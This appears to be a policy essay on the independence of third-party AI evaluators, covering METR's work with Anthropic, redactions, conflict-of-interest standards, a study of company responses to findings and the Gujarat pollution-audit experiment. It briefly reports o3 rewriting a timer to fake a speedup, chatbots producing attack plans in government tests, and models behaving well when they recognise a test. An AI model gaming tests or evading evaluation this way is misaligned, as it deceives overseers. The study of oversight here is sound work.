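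Even an evaluator whose staff care only about preventing disasters may soften a report without being threatened. If a harsh report might mean losing access to a more dangerous model next year, the staff may sincerely believe that a milder report will do more good.

METR takes donations, but it accepts no payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does, however, accept free tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge their customers. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that an organisation accepting millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent. METR could probably use its donations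 to buy the tokens it uses for ordinary analysis, which would largely answer this objection, but it would still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

Staff may also hope to work for the company they assess. The member of METR's November team who discussed a job with Anthropic had a personal reason to please the company until they declined its offer. A nonprofit would struggle to match the salary and shares that a leading AI company can offer, so other evaluators will probably face the same conflict of interest.

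### From a veto to redactions that readers know about

METR's agreements with Anthropic gave the company different powers over different publications. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report under terms that let the company veto publication. The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under looser terms. That report covered the danger of AI agents acting against their developers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

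Anthropic had a veto again in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could block their review or redact any part of it. METR had begun this work before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators, and the reviewers expected later work to have different terms. For METR's two documents of November 5, Anthropic no longer had a veto but could make redactions, which METR could disclose.

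| METR publication | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report (May 2026) | Veto publication | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies (May 2026) | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit | METR undertook to note any redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report (October 2026) | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
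| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November 2026) | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic never used its strongest power in these cases, but it made heavy use of its weaker power to redact, probably because METR had seen more for the November assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so the review probably contained few secrets. For the November assessment, METR had studied internal data and interviewed staff for eleven weeks. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of interference, because an evaluator with little access may have written nothing worth removing.

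A veto can distort what the public learns even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 reviews, six of them seriously unfavourable, and the company blocks four of those six. The public sees 16 reviews, of which two are unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. The evaluator can still truthfully state in each of the 16 that the company removed nothing from it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has ever blocked a METR review, but under a veto readers would learn of a blocked review only if the agreement let the evaluator tell them. An evaluator might also soften a draft before sending it because the company could block it.

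The November terms were better because readers knew that something was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, which a veto could have suppressed. But METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information, so the right to disclose a redaction has limits.

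A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of its own report, without redacting the evaluator's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions on which the company had requested comment, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. A reader who knew only that there were no such redactions could easily have overestimated how complete the public record was.

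### When others ask to see the evidence

In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. The company refused. In a letter dated December 4, its head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), repeated that the redacted material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

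The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

If Anthropic's only concern is that rivals will learn its methods, the confidential copy Byrne requested carries much less risk than publication, though committees can leak. Showing the hidden evidence to a small group of technically trained readers would carry less risk still, and they could tell the committee whether it supported METR's estimate without passing it on. If Anthropic refused that too, its concern about rivals would be a weaker explanation for the refusal.

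Giving evaluators more access doesn't by itself solve this problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. An evaluator who sees more confidential material may reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers then have to take more of it on trust, as METR's November work illustrates.

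Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established standards. But AI companies don't make claims about risk in a standard form that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments nobody else can examine.

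Her argument applies strongly to questions such as whether AI caused most of a company's recent progress. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to combine the evidence on that question, so other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. The argument applies less to questions such as whether a company monitors its training runs, which an evaluator can check with fairly little interpretation.

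### Evaluators move into the companies

In September 2026, several company leaders called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside a company with access close to that of its senior staff. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in his essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted the evaluators to check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also posted about embedding evaluators. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

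Anthropic chose a consulting firm, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Under the agreement announced on September 18, Accenture's staff will probe new models for flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet existed. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

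Accenture can supply far more people than a nonprofit, and it is large enough to survive losing one client. But its wider business with Anthropic gives it a reason to avoid a public quarrel. An Accenture evaluator who embarrassed Anthropic might also upset colleagues who use or sell Anthropic's products. METR has no such business, but it has only about 35 employees.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team had six members, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, and the company provided computers and a place to work. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes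 that the company kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators can instead see the material and then publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise in assessing advanced models, should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

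Embedded evaluators can't easily stay independent of the company's operations. Six people who work in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its tools depend on it every day, although their salaries come from elsewhere. They can see things that a visitor would miss, such as whether staff follow a written rule when a deadline approaches. But they may also come to share the staff's assumptions about which risks are normal. Regular rotation would reduce that danger, but some of what the evaluators had learned would be lost each time.

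OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments in November. Its assessors include Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI lets both sides learn what works, but Apollo presumably also wants the pilot renewed, and OpenAI can easily decline if it dislikes the findings.

### The five conditions of September 18

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on how embedding should work. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, starting with meaningful independence. AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or do other significant business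 with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on what they find.

Accenture appears to fail this condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The letter doesn't forbid a company from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This is a large exception, because a fixed fee meets that requirement, yet the evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

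The second condition is that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic has begun to do the first of these. Having several evaluators gives some protection against the errors or sympathies of any one, but they can all share a bias if each needs the same company's permission to return.

The third condition, transparency, bears most directly on the November redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum would let evaluators speak directly to a company's board, narrow confidentiality agreements, and allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The company would also have to finish redacting within a limited time. Anthropic could probably justify many of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property, so readers might have learned little more under this condition.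 The letter doesn't ask companies to release withheld material later, when it would be worth less to a rival. If they did, METR would write knowing that outsiders would eventually criticize its reasoning.

The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings. It mentions lawsuits and loss of funding but not the loss of future access, the penalty a company could impose most quietly, by choosing a different evaluator next time. A multi-year agreement with stated grounds for ending it would make such a decision more visible.

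The last condition in the letter is that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The terms of METR's team at Anthropic come close to meeting this condition.

Many of the signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, SecureBio, FAR.AI and METR itself, though all signed in a personal capacity. They would gain influence, and some would gain work, if every leading company had to embed evaluators, so the letter isn't a neutral judgment on whether embedding is a good idea. Their interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and several of the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies. The signatories call embedding a complement to other oversight, not a replacement.

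### AEF-1, clause by clause

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to define such conditions. AEF-1 is a standard of about 19 pages published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce, SecureBio and METR adopted it early. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and academic publishing and finds it full of loopholes.

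Section 2.2 of the standard bars the "system provider", the company whose model is under evaluation, from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that the clause does not cover the company's competitors. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not prohibit the arrangement. The American cardiology societies are stricter about people who write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

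The Goodfire case raises an unusual concern about independence, that a rival's stake might make an evaluator too harsh. The stake could also make OpenAI reluctant to share secrets. As Bak-Coleman himself notes, nothing in the public announcements indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the investment is a fact for readers to weigh.

The question in Section 2.4(5) is whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously employed by the company or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover people who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question. Another is a researcher who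 left OpenAI for METR and contributed to its May report on four companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not include the researcher's earlier job at OpenAI.

Section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and a careful evaluator could read this general duty as covering both cases. METR disclosed the job talks although no specific question covered them, and Bak-Coleman links to that disclosure as his evidence. The general duty did not lead to a similar disclosure about the former OpenAI employee in the checklist. Adding two specific questions, one about the past four years and one about job talks, would be an easy improvement, because a general duty depends on evaluators noticing their own conflicts.

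Other gaps would be harder to close. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says it can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. A disclosure rule would do little about that problem, since every private evaluator would have to disclose the same thing. A remedy would have to take some control over access away from the company.

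### Donors, friends and former colleagues

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the funding and career ties of the forum's members. Bak-Coleman writes that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and whose donors have long supported work on AI risk. He describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He mapped these connections with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report errors.

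Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with links to their investors funded the groups that inspected them. Many people would distrust the inspectors without waiting for proof that a report was false. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is similar. It is whether a reasonable person outside METR, given the full details of a conflict, would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman complains that METR and the other evaluators apply such tests to individual employees when the larger problem is the evaluators' funding structure.

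Gyges makes the case against METR in more detail. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former head, Holden Karnofsky, led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

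METR seems to have mostly ended its direct link to that funder, as Gyges accepts. But its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. The personal ties deserve more weight than this indirect funding, because people often find it hard to criticise friends but rarely protect a distant donor's investment.

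Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors embedded in banks. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish a bank, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR stays at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. The November assessment also took just about six person-months of work, to study a company with thousands of employees. That was enough to examine one question in some depth, but far too little to supervise the company as a regulator supervises a bank.

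Some attacks on these ties are more political. Two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Kevin Bass (2026) called on X for a congressional investigation of what he called the Anthropic Network. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic into his foundation, Good Ventures, and the stake grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass argues that the foundation pays for evaluators and for journalism about AI danger, and that METR can't risk harming the company whose success supports its funders. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

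That conclusion is wrong in the ordinary sense, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Bass's broader theory is also very hard to test, because he can say that METR is protecting the investment if it reassures the public, and that it is promoting Anthropic's models and the case for regulation if it warns of danger. Still, he raises a reasonable question about disclosure. A donor who moves shares into a charitable foundation can no longer profit from them personally, but if the shares rise, the foundation has more to give and the groups it supports may benefit. An evaluator could list its large donors' known stakes in AI companies without accepting the rest of his argument.

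Defenders of today's evaluators can reply that few others have the skill to do this work. Someone who has never trained or tested an advanced model may not notice when a weak scaffold hides an ability, or when a model behaves well only because it recognised a test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Many people with this expertise gained it at AI companies or in the small research community that the same donors supported, so banning anyone with such ties would exclude much of the available talent.

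That reply is a good argument against a ban but not against disclosure. PNAS lets scientists with industry grants publish, but requires them to declare the grants. More money and time would also ease the shortage of skilled people. METR could use some of its new funding to train auditors and statisticians who have never worked in AI and pair them with its specialists.

### What would show that a finding had changed

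Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to favour one result, even if that reason never affects the result. Bak-Coleman, Gyges and Bass base their arguments on many such reasons, not on an example of METR changing a conclusion to suit a company. They can be right that the public has grounds for distrust even if every METR finding is accurate.

METR's published record is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that outside evaluators only want to please the company they review. In May, when Anthropic could veto the review, METR wrote that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, shortly after Anthropic had given METR staff desks and computers, METR called it plausible that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold in July, which Anthropic had publicly denied.

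The same record can't rule out milder influence. METR has usually agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low, and readers can't tell from the final text whether an earlier draft was more critical. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review, and they describe the small changes they did make. Their statement is useful evidence, though it comes from the people whose independence is in question.

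The two versions of METR's May review offer a better check. An appendix explains the differences between them, so anyone can see how much Anthropic's expected corrections affected METR's criticism. METR recommended the original to readers.

Evaluators could extend that practice to the drafts companies see before publication. METR could deposit its first complete draft with a neutral body before sending it to the company. The body could later confirm, without revealing secret material, whether any conclusion had changed and whether METR had given a reason. This would not detect an evaluator who softened the report while writing it, but it would expose pressure from the company to change specific sentences during its review.

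## What companies did after outside evaluators reported hazards

An outside evaluator can keep full control of its report and still achieve little if the company ignores the findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often companies act on such findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026. Of the 179 outside findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

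### How the researchers selected and coded the findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and classed 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The last requirement makes the results harder for companies to dismiss, because their own policies treat such hazards as important.

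Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 had a mitigation that met all these conditions.

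The researchers also looked for signs that policymakers had taken up any of the 211 adverse findings. They found such signs for 40 (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action.

A case from April 2025 doesn't meet the definition of a response. METR had asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. According to ARI's *Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI reported this in o3's system card. Publishing the result is useful to outsiders, but it isn't a mitigation. To meet the definition, OpenAI would also have had to announce a change and say that METR's finding had prompted it.

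A general promise wouldn't meet the definition either. On the day the Belfer Center published its study, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026) reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety. The tests came out too late for the study. They would also have been awkward to code because GAO's summary identifies the platforms only by letter, so its readers could not match a fix that a company later announced to a particular result.

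### How many hazards companies may have fixed quietly

Companies may have fixed some of the 86 percent of hazards that drew no visible response. A company may fix a problem without crediting the person who found it, perhaps because its own staff had already noticed it or because describing the fix would help attackers get around it. The 25 visible responses are therefore consistent with very different repair rates. If companies credit an outsider for half of their fixes, they fixed about 50 of the 179 hazards and left 72 percent unfixed. If they credit an outsider for only one fix in seven, they fixed about 175, or nearly all of them.

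There is some evidence that companies fix hazards that evaluators report to them privately. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had evaluated more than 30 models when it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it wrote that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to a UK government factsheet, companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The government has an interest in presenting its institute as effective, but the claim is plausible because a private warning lets a company repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. If UK AISI never publishes the finding, the Belfer figures include neither the hazard nor the repair.

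*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relied on public documents. The researchers invited corrections from the 178 companies whose contact details they had, but still thought this reliance had probably led them to underestimate what companies do. They suggested surveying or interviewing companies, and using incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence.

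Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also requires judgment. If an evaluator shows that users can get dangerous biological advice by disguising their questions, and the company blocks only the disguise the evaluator used, one coder may call the response fair and another may call it token. Casper had also already taken a public position on outside oversight by signing the September 2026 open letter that called for embedded evaluators. But even if the coders had wrongly rejected 20 responses as too weak, the share without an adequate response would still be 75 percent.

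Timing could also inflate the figure. Companies had more than three years to respond to the oldest findings but less than six months for those from the summer of 2026. Some academic reports probably appeared after the company had replaced the model they tested, so a specific fix no longer made sense.

The study is more convincing as evidence about companies' accountability than about the safety of their models. An outsider who reads that a model has a dangerous flaw can seldom find out whether the company fixed it, disputed it or accepted it. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude only that there is little public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways others can attribute and verify. A company could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a short response to each adverse finding, and it could withhold the technical details until it had fixed the flaw.

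It may also be unclear who inside a company must respond to an evaluator's warning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. An evaluator can then warn a company where nobody has both the duty to act and the power to delay a launch.

### Less force may have meant less pressure

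Campbell expected the pressure to distort a measure to grow as people use it for decisions. If outside findings rarely oblige a company to do anything, it has had less reason to distort them than its own test results, which help decide whether a model launches. Outside evaluators may therefore have escaped much of the pressure felt by company testers, such as those at OpenAI who had a week to evaluate GPT-4o. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that the companies ran 68 percent of them themselves.

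Companies would have more reason to prevent adverse findings if regulators acted on them more often. As a rough illustration, suppose that binding action costs a company $100 million. If it follows one adverse finding in 211, as in the Belfer study, each adverse finding has an expected cost of less than $500,000. If regulators acted on half of such findings, the expected cost would be $50 million, and preventing one would be worth about a hundred times as much to the company. The company might then give its evaluators less time, argue over every sentence or choose a more lenient evaluator the next year.

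Companies can have reason to obstruct outside research even when it has no legal force, because a bad result can embarrass them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned in February 2025 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection. The Belfer figures cannot show how many adverse findings are missing because nobody was allowed to look for them or because an evaluator thought it wiser not to report them.

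The events of September 2026 fit Campbell's prediction. Company leaders were calling for embedded evaluators, and the White House preferred that the industry police itself, so the choice of evaluators became important. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

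Curi reports no attempt to change a finding. The attacks are evidence that evaluators attract more scrutiny as their role grows, but they do not show that the scrutiny has corrupted any results.

Outside findings still have little legal force in many places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions on evaluation and finds that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Requirements for independence in these jurisdictions usually come from financial supervision or data protection rather than AI law. But LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so pressure on evaluators may soon grow.

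*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes treating an evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators would decide what the company must do, courts could consider the findings when deciding who is liable, and insurers could use them to set terms. Companies would not be allowed to suppress the findings or make payment depend on them. Separating the job of reporting hazards from the job of deciding how to respond could reduce some of the pressure on the evaluator, but only if regulators weigh the evidence themselves. If they order a delay whenever an evaluator reports danger, the company gains as much from influencing the evaluator as from influencing the regulator. Many of the bodies in the proposal do not exist yet.

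METR's critical findings about Anthropic show that an evaluator can be candid when its findings carry no legal penalty. They are weaker evidence of how evaluators would behave if the law let a finding stop a launch. Before such a law takes effect, governments could have evaluators store their test records and companies keep the tested versions of their models. Afterward, a new team could retest some of those models, which would help reveal whether evaluators had started to find less danger in the same models than their predecessors did.

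### Do evaluations mainly make companies look respectable?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues in his 2026 essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that these regimes do harm. According to a summary by Torchbearer Community, a group he co-founded, his central point is that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them, and no meaningful regulation yet halts or constrains a model because of an evaluation. Alfour thinks that evaluators give companies free testing and good publicity, and that they reassure the public by not talking about human extinction. He would rather the money and talent went to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI also campaigns for.

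Companies do value the reassurance that outside evaluation provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for inviting outsiders, including to catch blind spots and to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. Alfour's description is fair if a company earns this trust and ignores the findings, but a company that fixes what the outsiders find has given the public something in return. Few responses are public and attributed, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on the findings.

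People who disagreed with Alfour replied that regulation does exist, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators' work had often helped to get such laws passed. They also argued that voluntary evaluations prepare for compulsory ones. Legislators struggle to require a test that nobody knows how to run, but if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make companies work with them.

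The Belfer figures show one binding action among 211 adverse findings, which is close to Alfour's claim that evaluations have never forced a company to do anything. SB 53 mainly holds companies to plans they write themselves, so it doesn't meet his demand for rules triggered by outside findings. But policymakers took up 40 of the findings, which suggests that evaluations inform policy even when companies don't visibly respond. Taking up a finding may mean little more than citing it, however, and nobody knows whether the same laws would have passed without these findings.

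Alfour's claim that evaluations crowd out campaigning is harder to test. Some engineers who test models would probably make poor lobbyists, and a donor who stopped funding evaluators might not fund a campaign for a ban. Frightening test results can also help campaigners. Alfour says ControlAI has sometimes cited evaluators' studies but found a public warning from leading AI experts more useful.

One person who thought Alfour overstated his case offered another argument for it. Politicians who hear that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may become too relaxed about the next model, even if the finding is accurate. The danger is real when models improve within months, but withholding reassuring results would distort the record and give people good reason to stop believing evaluators. Evaluators could instead state how long they expect a reassuring result to remain valid, as METR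 did when it gave a six-month forecast with its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Alfour also objects that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because companies are allowed to carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. This is a strong objection to how governments use evaluations today, but not a reason to stop running them, since companies would also need tests to prove their models safe. Anthropic voluntarily put the burden of proof on itself when it decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. A law could impose a similar rule on every developer, but it would need people outside the companies who could judge whether the proof was good enough.

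## Who picks and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and rules for AI

Whoever hires an auditor can influence the findings. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that six companies that had signed its AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

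Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired their own pollution auditors for more than a decade when four economists and the state regulator tested what happens when factories cannot choose their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year randomised experiment.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

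In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

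Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants wanted low readings, much as AI companies usually want low scores on dangerous capability evaluations, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business.

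### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 entered a reformed audit system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed system, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

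In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for particulate matter, an air pollutant, show how the two systems differed.

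| Share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The rechecks showed that the readings just below the limit were not mainly accurate reports from plants that had cleaned up only as much as the law required. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring.

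Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement can't be due simply to better firms joining the reform. But auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just under the limit than the rechecks found.

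The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

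Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because accurate reports changed what a plant did when it had reason to expect a severe penalty, and the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

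### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the reformed system got the assigned auditor, the central payment and the rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have taken a larger sample. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the parts would work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still file a false report. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks, and central payment would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor.

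The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling as they cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The other plants showed no such jump, which suggests the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change affecting the reformed plants at the start of the second year could have contributed.

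Gujarat then adopted only part of the reform. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the on-site rechecks had not begun by 2019. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. By the researchers' own reasoning, this omission is serious because a plant can still offer its assigned auditor a side payment. The 80 percent figure comes from a stronger system than the one the state now runs.

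### What carries over to AI

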